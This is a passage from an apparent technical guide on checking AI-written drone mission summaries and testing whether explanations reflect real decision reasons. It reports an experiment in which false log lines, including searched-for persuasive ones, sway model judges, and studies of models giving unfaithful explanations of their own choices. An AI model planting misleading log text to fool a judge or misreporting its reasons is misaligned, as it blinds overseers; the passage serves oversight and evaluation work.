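| The battery was at 38% when the drone left A | Decision 9,337: battery 38% | Supported |
| The drone left A for B at 31 min 7 s | Decision 9,337, at 31 min 7.4 s | Supported |
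| The drone reported its departure within 10 seconds | Report sent 13.6 seconds after it left | Contradicted |
| B was a fishing boat | No entry identifies B | Uncheckable |

Support is 18/20, or 90%.

A second person lists eight important events: the order to follow A, the departure from A, the late report of that departure, the inspection of B, the second drone's loss of vessel C, the gap in the ground station's log, the return at minute 70 and the landing. The summary mentions all of them except the loss of C and the gap in the log, so coverage is 6/8, or 75%. The late report counts as mentioned even though the summary gets its timing wrong, because that mistake already lowers the support score.

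Each score is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A summary consisting only of "The drone took off" would have 100% support and no coverage. A copy of the whole log would score 100% on both, so the reviewer also needs to set a maximum length.

The battery claim passes because the battery was at 38%. But it came from the sentence "With its battery down to 38%, the drone left A to inspect B", and most readers would take the low battery as the reason for leaving. In the replays, the drone went to B almost as often with a fuller battery. Splitting the sentence removed the suggested cause and left two true statements. If the sentence had used "because", the checker would have had a third claim to check. It would have marked that claim "uncheckable", since no log entry shows what the drone would have done with a fuller battery. The 90% therefore includes a claim that could badly mislead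 the commander.

An uncheckable claim may still be true. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that human writers often add outside information on purpose to give context, whereas language models more often make it up, so checking only against the source penalises human writers more. If the engineer phoned the harbour and then added that B was a fishing boat, the summary should cite the call. If nobody can provide a source, the claim should be removed. It also helps to report the three counts with the percentage, because someone who ignored the uncheckable claim would calculate 18/19, or 95%.

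### Why the summary has to be split

A reviewer who judges a summary as a whole may miss false sentences in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found evidence of this in *Averaging Bias*. They took four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source document, and had five language models judge every sentence separately. Depending on the collection, 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected.

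An annotator then compared 78 of those sentences with the sources and confirmed that 61 were wrong. The original labelers seem to have passed many summaries because most of the sentences were right. Some sentences that people had passed also contained an unsupported part, so it's worth splitting sentences into parts and checking each one.

Software can split a summary into separate facts. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million short facts. Three other models checked that each fact came from its summary, and the researchers discarded only 0.22% of the facts. This check guards against invented claims but would not detect the loss of a word such as "with" or "because".

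### Deciding what the summary should have mentioned

A reviewer who checks summaries only for false statements can miss large differences in how many key facts they include. Zhou and colleagues compared 28 models on summaries of conversations such as meetings and medical consultations. The average share of supported facts ranged only from 91.0% to 96.4%, while the share of key facts mentioned ranged from 42.2% to 81.7%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were practically equal on support, at 96.4% and 96.3%, but GPT-5 mentioned 81.7% of the key facts and GPT-4o only 59.6%. These models are no longer current, and the prompt just asked them to summarise the conversation.

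Coverage depends on who decides what is important. To make their lists, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro extract key facts from each conversation and then review its own choices. They accepted the facts it kept and had pairs of people reconsider the ones it rejected. The pairs' agreement was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One such disagreement matters a lot when the list has only eight events. If another person had left the gap in the ground station's log off the list, the drone's summary would have scored 6/7, or 86%.

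For the drone, a program could build the list from the flagged decisions, missed deadlines and gaps in the log. But if the same program also selected the evidence for the summary, any event it overlooked would be missing from both the list and the summary, and coverage would look better than it was. Someone should therefore add events from other sources, such as the operator's notes, the patrol boat's video or the randomly chosen segments of the flight.

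### Numbers, times and plan states

Ordinary code can check most numerical claims. To check "the battery was at 38% when the drone left A", the code looks up the battery field in decision 9,337 and compares the values. The query must specify the right drone, field and moment, because the second drone's battery might also have been at 38% at some point.

The program also needs a rule for rounding. The grading instructions in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) require numbers and dates to match exactly, which would reject "about 29 minutes" for 28 min 57 s. A better rule for a mission summary is to round the recorded value to the precision of the claim before comparing them. Units must also match, or the program will accept "9 knots" when the record shows 9 m/s.

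A claim that something didn't happen requires a complete log. The drone's command log can support "the drone received no order to leave A", but not "nobody sent an order", because the ground station's log for that minute is missing.

Scores that count the words shared by a summary and a reference text are a poor substitute for these queries. Ma and colleagues note that such scores only partly reflect how useful a log summary is in an incident. Replacing "9 m/s" with "9 knots" would make the speed wrong but change only one word, so the score would hardly fall.

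If the robot follows an explicit plan, a program can check whole descriptions in a similar way. Argenziano, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, did this for a grape-harvesting robot. A planner worked out the robot's actions, and GPT-4o answered questions about what the robot was doing, had done and would do next. A second copy of GPT-4o turned each answer into simple facts, such as the robot's location, which the researchers compared with the facts that were true at each step of the plan. If f̂ is the set of facts in the answer and f is the set of true facts, then

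soundness = |f̂ ∩ f| / |f̂| and completeness = |f̂ ∩ f| / |f|.

For the past and the future, they averaged the scores over the steps concerned. They ran 30 trials for each kind of question.

| Question | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing now? | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| What did you do so far? | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| What are you going to do next? | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Soundness corresponds to support. Completeness differs from coverage because it counts every true fact about the state, including many that readers don't need, so a score of 0.67 isn't necessarily bad. Answers also became less accurate for steps further from the moment of the question, which is a reason to check the early part of a long mission carefully.

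The test was fairly easy, because GPT-4o was given the whole plan. The second copy may also have made mistakes when it converted the answers into facts. The researchers compared the answers with the plan's states, but a reviewer needs to know what actually happened. If a robot dropped a bunch of grapes without detecting it, a summary could match the plan and still be false.

### How often model judges are wrong

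Many claims, such as "the drone kept its distance from B", can't be checked with a simple query. An entailment model or a model judge can check them instead. An entailment model is usually a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. A model judge is a general language model that receives the claim and the evidence and returns a verdict. Both work best with text, so a program should first turn the log entries into sentences.

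In *TracSum* (2025), an entailment model's average scores for medical summaries came within three points of a human annotator's. But the comparison covered only 10 abstracts, and averages can be close even when many individual verdicts differ.

Larger tests are less encouraging. The standard collection, LLM-AggreFact, contains claims from summaries and answers, each labelled by people as supported or unsupported by a document. Researchers score judges on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that a system combining three models matched the best published result as of mid-November 2026. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a verdict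 and a probability but no text. Both teams work for AI companies, but they released their predictions for others to check.

| Study | Judge | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson | Three models combined | 29,320 claims | 79.5% balanced accuracy |
| Do Rosario and Atef | GPT-6 Astra | 495 claims | 73.8% balanced accuracy; accepted 14% of unsupported claims |
| Do Rosario and Atef | Jev | The same 495 claims | 73.3% balanced accuracy; accepted 23% of unsupported claims |
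| Zhou and colleagues | Seven models, separately | 2,625 facts from conversation summaries | 75% to 87% balanced accuracy |
| *Averaging Bias* | Five small open models, separately | 492 sentences from summaries | Wrong on about 10% to 29% of sentences |

Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human labels. A reviewer should ask for both error rates, as the two middle rows show. GPT-6 Astra and Jev have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra only 28. Judges are better at checking coverage. When Zhou and colleagues had the same seven models decide whether a summary mentioned a given key fact, the models' F1 scores were 93% to 96%.

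When tested alone, two of the models in GauntletScore each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a judge with these rates checked the drone's summary, which has 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, it would on average wrongly flag about 2 supported claims and catch 1.3 unsupported ones. The chance of catching both unsupported claims would be 0.67², or 45%. The judge would give an entirely accurate summary a support score of only about 89%, and a summary with 10% unsupported claims about 83%, so its score isn't comparable with a count made by hand.

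Using two judges helps only if the reviewer decides which error matters more. If the judges' mistakes were independent, flagging a claim when either judge objected would catch 89% of unsupported claims but accept only 79% of supported ones. Flagging a claim only when both objected would accept 99% of supported claims but catch just 45% of unsupported ones. Real judges share some mistakes, so the two rules differ less in practice. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) flags a claim in summaries of financial texts when either judge objects. GauntletScore requires two models to agree before it counts a contradiction. Compared with its strictest model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

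A judge should see only the entries that bear on the claim. In the emergency-call study by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.2's success rate fell from about 78% to 42% as its input grew from roughly 1,800 to 3,000 tokens. Newer models handle far longer texts, but a short excerpt also lets a person quickly verify the judge's verdict.

None of these tests used mission logs, so an engineer should test the judge on the drones' records. Genuine summaries may contain too few errors for this, but the engineer can plant some, for instance by changing units or attributing one drone's actions to the other. If the judge catches 45 of 50 planted errors, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%.

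### When a log line sways the judge

Some claims can be checked only against video, but giving the judge the robot's log as well can sway its judgement, as an experiment from October 2026 shows. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested three vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on 240 short clips of robots handling objects. People had labelled half of the clips as showing progress towards the goal and half as showing a loss of progress.

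Each judge saw the task and up to 12 frames, and had to decide which way the task was going. The researchers then added one sentence, presented as the robot's execution log. In one version, the sentence falsely stated that the robot was advancing the task. In a control version of similar length, it described only how the camera had recorded the frames.

Most of the progress clips came from the beginning of a task, so a judge might have guessed the answer without following the movement. The researchers therefore limited the main comparison to clips of lost progress that a judge got right both when played normally and when played in reverse, which made "progress" the right answer.

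| Judge | Clips | Verdicts changed by the false line | Changed by the neutral line | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 9.5 (3.3 to 16.3) |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 18.9 (11.0 to 28.4) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 35.2 (24.2 to 46.4) |

Asking again with no log changed 5 or 6 verdicts per judge, so the effect of a log has to be measured against that baseline. On the 56 clips that all three judges had judged correctly, the effect on Gemini nearly disappeared. False log lines about losing progress had an even larger effect on clips of successful work, up to 56 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

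The researchers also tried to find more persuasive lines. They had another model write eight false claims that the task was complete, then looked for one that changed the verdict twice in a row. With Qwen, they found one for 37 of the 73 clips, compared with 7 when they used unrelated log lines. They found no such effect with Gemini.

Judges were misled much less often when the prompt included a sentence warning that the log might be inaccurate and telling them to rely on the frames. With this warning, the false line changed only 1 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 verdicts, compared with 32 without it. For clips of lost progress with a false line, the warning raised Gemini's accuracy from 73% to 91% and Qwen's from 58% to 81%. However, the judges also benefited less from accurate lines. An accurate line raised Gemini's accuracy on clips of lost progress by 11.7 points without the warning, but not at all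 with it.

The logs were artificial, the images had low detail and the judges did little or no reasoning before answering, so the effect may differ in other settings. But Zhao and Yang point out that a log line can be false without bad intent. For example, a controller can report success after an object has slipped from the gripper.

They advise withholding the log when the judge has to assess something visible. To check the claim that the drone circled vessel B twice, the judge should get the video without the log. The claim itself might also sway the judge, so it's probably safer to ask how many times the drone circled the vessel and have a program compare the answer with the summary.

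### How many claims to check

A reviewer who has checked all 20 claims in one summary knows its support score exactly, but judging how reliable the summaries are in general requires a sample. If a reviewer checks 60 independent claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be near 5%, as with the 60 random flight segments, because the chance of finding no errors at that rate is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 claims without an error.

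Claims from one mission aren't independent. If the program misaligned the two drones' clocks, every time in the summary might be wrong, and if it got them right, every time might be right. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of claims per mission and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same mission go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If the 60 claims came from three missions, with 20 claims each and ρ = 0.2, the divisor would be 4.8. The sample would be worth only about 12 or 13 independent claims, and an error rate of about 21% would still be possible.

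It's therefore better to check one random claim from each of 60 missions than 60 claims from three missions. When a sample contains several claims per mission, the analysis should keep each mission's claims together. Zhao and Yang calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole robot episodes instead of single clips. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which checks model-written accounts against structured evidence, similarly resamples related results as a group.

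### Weighting errors by consequence

The 75% coverage score gives the landing and the loss of vessel C equal weight. A reviewer can instead weight each event by importance before anyone reads the summary. Suppose the departure from A and the loss of C get 5 points each, the gap in the ground station's log gets 3, the late report and the return at minute 70 get 2 each, and the other three events get 1 each, for a total of 20. The summary left out events worth 8 points, so its weighted coverage is 12/20, or 60%.

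The weights are a matter of judgement, and the commander and the engineer may well disagree about them. But setting them in advance makes it harder to excuse an omission later.

Weights also suit less serious false claims. A summary might lose 1 point for giving a wind speed in the wrong unit and 5 for reporting a missed deadline as met. Some errors are too serious to average. If a summary falsely states that an operator approved the departure from A, an investigator could blame the wrong person, even if the other 19 claims are correct. The reviewer should send such a summary back whatever its score.

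Rosario and Atef argue for a strict judge, because rejecting a true claim usually leads only to another check, whereas accepting a false one makes it look verified. Hobbs and Hinson warn, however, that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the judge. A reasonable compromise is for a person to check every claim about orders, approvals, harm and missed deadlines, while the judge checks the rest and a person reviews a random sample of its verdicts.

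## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision

The facts in the sentence "With its battery down to 38%, the drone left A to inspect B, its likely vessel of interest" match the mission record, but the wording implies two reasons for leaving, the low battery and B's high classifier score. The replays showed a clear effect for the score but not for the battery. They also showed a clear effect for the weak radio link, which the sentence doesn't mention.

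### Comparing the stated reasons with the replays

If an engineer has already replayed the decision, scoring the explanation takes a few minutes.

1. List the inputs that the replays changed, and decide how large an effect makes an input a reason. Here, the whole 95% interval has to lie above 10 percentage points.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen the replay results list the reasons in the explanation, including those that a word such as "with" only implies.
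3. Sort the inputs into four groups.

| | Changed the decision in the replays | Didn't clearly change it |
|---|---|---|
| Given as a reason | B's classifier score | Battery |
| Not given as a reason | Link quality | Wind |

Precision is the share of the stated reasons that the replays support, here 1 of 2. Recall is the share of the reasons found by replay that the explanation states, also 1 of 2.

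Precision and recall give the score and the link equal weight. To weight recall by effect size, the engineer divides the total effect of the correct reasons given by the total effect of all the reasons found. The score had an effect of 81 points and the link 57, so the sentence's weighted recall is 81/(81 + 57), or 59%. If the sentence had given the battery and the link instead, precision and recall would still be 50%, but weighted recall would fall to 57/138, or 41%. The two effects overlap, and using their Shapley values of 56.5 and 32.5 avoids counting the overlap twice, which gives the original sentence a weighted recall of 63%.

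An explanation could get perfect recall by listing every input. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a score that prevents this. It is the correlation between whether an input influenced the decision and whether the explanation mentions it:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

where a counts the influential inputs that the explanation mentions, b the mentioned inputs that had no influence, c the influential ones it leaves out, and d the rest.

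| Reasons given | Precision | Recall | Recall weighted by effect | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and B's score | 50% | 50% | 59% | 0 |
| Battery and link | 50% | 50% | 41% | 0 |
| B's score alone | 100% | 50% | 59% | 0.58 |
| All four inputs | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

(In the last row the formula gives 0/0, which Cheah and colleagues treat as no correlation.) By this measure, the flawed sentence is no better than a random choice of inputs. Four inputs are far too few for a stable correlation, so an engineer should pool counts from many decisions before relying on φ.

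Recall also depends on the cut-off. If the engineer had required the interval to lie above 60 points, the link would not have counted as a reason, and the same sentence would have had perfect recall. The engineer should therefore set the cut-off before reading the explanation.

Agreement with the replays also covers only the inputs that somebody tested. If an unlogged timer drove the decision, an explanation that left it out would not score any lower. An explanation that the drone left "because the link was strong" would also get credit for mentioning the link, even if a weak link was the real cause, unless the person listing the reasons also records their direction.

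### Predicting what the system would do in nearby cases

A reader who knows why the drone left A should be able to predict when it would do so again. Simulatability tests this. A predictor, who can be a person or a language model, sees the original decision and a slightly different situation and predicts the system's choice, once without the explanation and once with it. The engineer then runs the system to see who was right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

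normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A gain of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that it misled the predictor.

The four replay conditions for minute 31 can serve as the nearby cases. A predictor who knows only that the drone went to B will probably predict B every time. One who has also read an explanation will probably predict that the drone won't go to B when a stated reason is removed. The table shows how many of the 100 runs in each condition each predictor would get right.

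| Changed input | Runs to B | No explanation | "Low battery, high score" | "High score, weak link" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical score for B | 11 | 11 | 89 | 89 |
| Typical link quality | 35 | 35 | 35 | 65 |
| Fuller battery | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Less wind | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Correct out of 400 | | 227 | 225 | 335 |

The flawed explanation has a normalised gain of (225 − 227)/(400 − 227), or about −1%, because its errors about the battery slightly outweigh what it gets right about the score. The explanation that matches the replays has a gain of 108/173, or 62%. No explanation could do better on these cases, because the planner's choices are partly random and the predictor has to give one answer for each condition.

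The result depends heavily on the choice of cases. Without the "fuller battery" row, the flawed explanation's gain would rise from −1% to 48%, because nothing would test its false half. The cases also can't be too different from the original. Mayne and colleagues describe an example from earlier research in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. A predictor then has to guess whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which mostly tests the model's knowledge of dollar bills.

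An explanation can also give the wrong reason for the drone's choices and still predict them correctly. It might cite distance instead of the weak radio link, much as a surrogate tree might split on distance. The error might not matter to a reviewer deciding whether to launch again on the same route, but it would matter to an engineer choosing between repairing the radio and changing the route.

### Building a system whose reason is known

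With a real planner, the engineer has to work out the reason for a decision before checking whether an explanation identifies it correctly. It can be easier to build a decision-maker that has only one possible reason for its decisions.

For example, an engineer could write two small controllers. One sends the drone to any vessel that scores above 0.70, and the other sends it to the nearest vessel whenever link quality falls below 0.5. With the inputs from minute 31, and B as the nearest other vessel, both would choose B. An explanation tool that receives only the log entry for that minute would have the same evidence in both cases, so it would probably give the same explanation twice and be wrong at least once. Over many decisions, the tool's score is

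correct explanations / all explanations,

where a correct explanation gives the built-in reason and no other.

A tool that passes may still fail on the full planner, which combines many inputs. A more realistic test keeps the full planner but feeds it a constant link quality. The log would still show the true values, so a tool might give a weak link as the reason for a decision even though the planner could not have responded to it. This test catches false reasons but doesn't show whether the tool can find the true ones.

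Language models have too many possible influences to be rebuilt around one reason, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead changed particular facts that a model worked from. A model edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher should answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", and so should a model edited to treat her as a lawyer. But "she is a researcher" is a true explanation only for the first model's answer. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by placing the new facts in the model's context instead of altering its weights. If an edit has no effect on the model, the supposedly true explanation is false too, so they also had to check how reliably the edits worked.

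### Giving the test a false explanation

Matched pairs like these make it possible to test the tests. A sound test of faithfulness has to score the true explanation above an equally fluent false one. Zaman and Srivastava measure how often it does, which they call diagnosticity:

D = (pairs in which the true explanation scores higher) / (all pairs).

A test that gave random scores would get about 50%.

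They tried seven published tests on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, in tasks such as checking facts and counting objects. All seven often failed to beat the random baseline. Tests that gave a graded score did better than those that only passed or failed an explanation, probably in part because a pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations the same result. One of the seven was a version of simulatability that measures whether the explanation helps someone predict the answer to the same question. Both explanations about Rihanna lead to "No", so that version could hardly separate them. The drone test above uses different situations, so it has a much better chance of telling two explanations apart.

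For the drone, a suitable false explanation is "With the wind at 9 m/s, the drone left A for B." Its facts match the record, its length and fluency are similar to those of a real summary sentence, and wind had no clear effect in the replays. It correctly scores 0 for both precision and recall when compared with the replays. A language model that grades explanations by reading them might well accept it.

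The false explanations have to be believable, because rejecting "the drone left A because of a volcanic eruption" is little evidence that a test works. The engineer also has to replay the decision before calling an explanation false, since an invented reason can turn out to be correct. Even 50 pairs can be too few. If a test picks the true explanation in 31 of them, its diagnosticity is 62%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 74%, so the test may be no better than chance.

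### Whether such tests work for language models

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can measure how faithfully a language model explains its own decisions. Tests that plant a misleading hint work only if the model follows the hint. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. Their own study is the main evidence that simulatability can serve as such an evaluation.

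Researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on real data tables, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave, and explained its answers. One of the seven datasets consisted of moral dilemmas. The researchers paired each question with a similar case from the same data, usually with one or two features changed, for a total of 7,000 pairs. Five other language models then predicted the answers.

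Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve.

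Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the three strongest models in each family, the gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own decisions. The difference was consistent, but the substitute explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the original gain. Most of the predictive value therefore came from information that another model could supply, perhaps the criteria any sensible model would apply to a heart patient. A good simulatability score is thus weak evidence that a model was reporting its own reasons, even if its explanation helps predict what it will do next.

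Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of themselves. They have three main objections:

- A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be chance.
- Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change an answer without any change in what the question means.
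- Removing part of an input can produce unnatural text, and the model may answer from its general knowledge anyway. Some models still name the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it.

Repeated runs address much of the first objection by showing that chance accounts for only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times and estimated the best gain that a perfect predictor could achieve. For Qwen3-32B, this maximum was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

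An engineer can account for sensitivity to wording by measuring the effect of a harmless edit and using it as a baseline. If a language-model agent were flying the drone and changed its choice in 10 of 100 runs when someone only reformatted the log, a 10-point effect from a better link would be little evidence that the link drove the decision. The drone's actual planner works from numbers, so formatting doesn't affect it.

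The objection about unnatural inputs is a good reason to use real cases, as Mayne and colleagues did. But removal tests can still be useful despite the sentiment example. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out that if the words cited in an explanation are removed and the answer stays the same, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

They set simulatability aside in a footnote, so they don't directly answer the case for it. Their objections are convincing reasons to add controls, but not to stop testing. They would rather judge explanations partly by whether people make better decisions with them. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so someone still has to test for faithfulness.

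The positive evidence is also limited. The models answered short questions and had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons. Explaining a two-hour mission is much harder. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average gain may not be enough for safety-critical uses. An agent whose explanations usually help could still have given a false reason for leaving A, and the engineer has to replay that decision to find out.

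### Training a model to disclose its reasons

If a program can score how well an explanation matches the effect of changing an input, it can also use that score to train the model. Cheah and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a single word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's supposed opinion, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

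In one experiment, the models learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between their answers and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But the models still tended to omit the influence from their explanations.

Reinforcement learning worked better. The researchers rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. For inserted words, φ rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For biased hints, they report 0.66 and 0.61. These figures are identical to those for yes-or-no training on biased hints, which may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

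The improvement carried over to new datasets but only weakly to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama reached 0.18 on biased hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints didn't help either model with inserted words. An agent trained to report when a commander's opinion influenced its decision might therefore still not report when a weak radio link did.

The researchers also created the answer key, a record of which insertions mattered, before training and didn't update it as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old key, instead of from more honest disclosure. They also didn't measure whether the models became worse at their tasks. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, which reduces the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but gives a reviewer less context.

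Anyone buying an agent trained this way should test it on influences that the training didn't include, and replay its current decisions to find out which inputs affect them.

### Two audits worth copying

An explanation can pass one check and fail another, so Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, report their checks separately. They trained a small model to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college, explain the estimate and recommend whether to enrol. It learned from the output of a larger statistical system. The audit has four layers:

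1. The numbers in the explanation add up to the estimate and match the model's own breakdown of it.
2. The variables it cites are the influential ones.
3. The recommendation is correct.
4. The model doesn't recommend the course to students it would harm.

Real data can't show how a student who took the course would have done without it, so the researchers also simulated students for whom they knew the course's true effect. Only 3 of the 21 variables changed that effect. When the small model learned from the true effects, it never cited an irrelevant variable. The table shows the results when it learned from realistic, imperfect estimates of the effects and the course benefited 97.1% of students.

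| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanations whose figures matched the model's own breakdown | 99.8% |
| Average share of cited variables that were irrelevant | 26.3% |
| Correct recommendations | 97.1% |
| Clearly harmed students to whom it recommended the course | 100% |

Recommending the course to everyone would also have been correct 97.1% of the time. On real data, the small model recommended it to all 1,834 students in the test, including the 34 for whom the larger system advised against it. The check on figures found no errors in 98.8% of the small model's explanations.

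The drone's engineers could use the same layers. The planner's breakdown for going to B gives 0.50 for finding vessels, 0.24 for radio contact and −0.10 for energy, which add up to 0.64. That confirms the arithmetic, but the engineers still need the replays to find out which inputs mattered. They should also count errors on dangerous decisions separately.

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, audited four tools that look for faults in software logs. Each tool gives every log event an attention weight, which engineers may read as a sign of what triggered the alarm. The researchers asked whether the event with the highest weight was the real cause of the fault, and whether removing that event made the tool less confident in its alarm. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, the top event was the real cause in only 13.7% of cases on average, and the cause was among the top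 five in 41.1%. Removing the top event had the expected effect in 61.3%. (One sentence in the paper gets the direction backwards, but the training method shows that lower confidence was the expected result.)

These measure different qualities. If a tool raised an alarm because of a harmless event and gave that event the highest weight, its explanation would be faithful even though its diagnosis was wrong. The removal test is a more direct test of faithfulness, but 61.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how often removing a random event lowers confidence. An engineer using the same audit method should include that comparison.

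He and colleagues then built their own tool, FaithLog, which scored 34.1% on finding the cause and 82.7% on the removal test. They trained it to be less confident when the top event was removed, so the second score partly reflects training for that test. As with models trained to disclose their reasons, a test it wasn't trained to pass would be more informative.

### Why tests disagree

Two sound tests can give opposite results for the same explanation because they measure different things. Before the turn, the language-model agent wrote a note citing B's score and the better link near B. If replays with freshly written reasoning showed that the score and the link both mattered, the note would have perfect precision and recall. But if an engineer deleted the note and the agent still went to B, the note would count as unfaithful in a test of whether the decision depended on the written reasoning,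 even though the reasons it gave were right.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined how much training a model to do better on one such test changes its scores on others. They used six tests and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Four tests alter the written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. Another compares the inputs that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the reasoning. The last makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes.

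Training on one of the four tests that alter the text improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common, about 36 would have improved by chance, so the tests overlap but can't replace one another. Training on the unlearning test more reliably improved scores on the tests that don't use unlearning, doing so in 47 of 55 comparisons. The unlearning test is therefore a better training target, though it requires access to the model's weights and can't detect any influence that the reasoning doesn't mention. In the thesis that includes this study, Sun concludes that no single metric is enough for every task.

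Asking people whether an explanation is convincing measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Their ratings also depend on their expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical language may impress a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind it. But even a drone expert can only judge whether a stated reason is a good one, not whether the drone acted on it. If a test of faithfulness involves people, it's better to have them predict what the drone will do in a changed situation than rate the explanation.

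### What a test report should state

A bare claim that an explanation is "85% faithful" is of little use, because the figure could come from any of these tests. A report on the flawed sentence could read:

The explanation for decision 9,337, made under flight software 4.2.1, was "With its battery down to 38%, the drone left A to inspect B, its likely vessel of interest." To test it, the decision was replayed with four inputs changed to typical values, one at a time, with 100 runs per condition. An input counted as a reason if the 95% interval for its effect lay above 10 points. B's score met this threshold, with an effect of 81 points (73 to 89), but battery level did not, at 2 points (−6 to 10). Link quality also met it, at 57 points (46 to 68), but the explanation left it out. Precision was therefore 1 of 2, because the test supported one of the two stated reasons, and recall was 1 of 2,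 because the explanation included one of the two reasons the test found. Recall weighted by effect size was 59%. A false explanation citing the wind, used as a control, scored 0 of 1 for precision and 0 of 2 for recall. The test did not cover pairs of inputs, the quality of the camera frame, or anything the drone didn't log.

The individual reasons matter more here than the totals. The commander needs to know that the battery is the unsupported reason, which "1 of 2" doesn't show. "Not supported" is more accurate than "false" because the battery's interval extends to 10 points.

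If the report covers an explanation tool rather than a single sentence of explanation, it should state how the engineers chose which decisions to test and give separate results for routine and critical ones. For a simulatability test, it should give the accuracy with and without the explanation, say who or what made the predictions, and list the nearby cases, since leaving out one row changed the drone's result from −1% to 48%. For a language model, it should also state how often the model's choice changed when nothing relevant had changed, and whether developers had trained the model on the same kind of test.

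## Displays and review procedures that help people find faults

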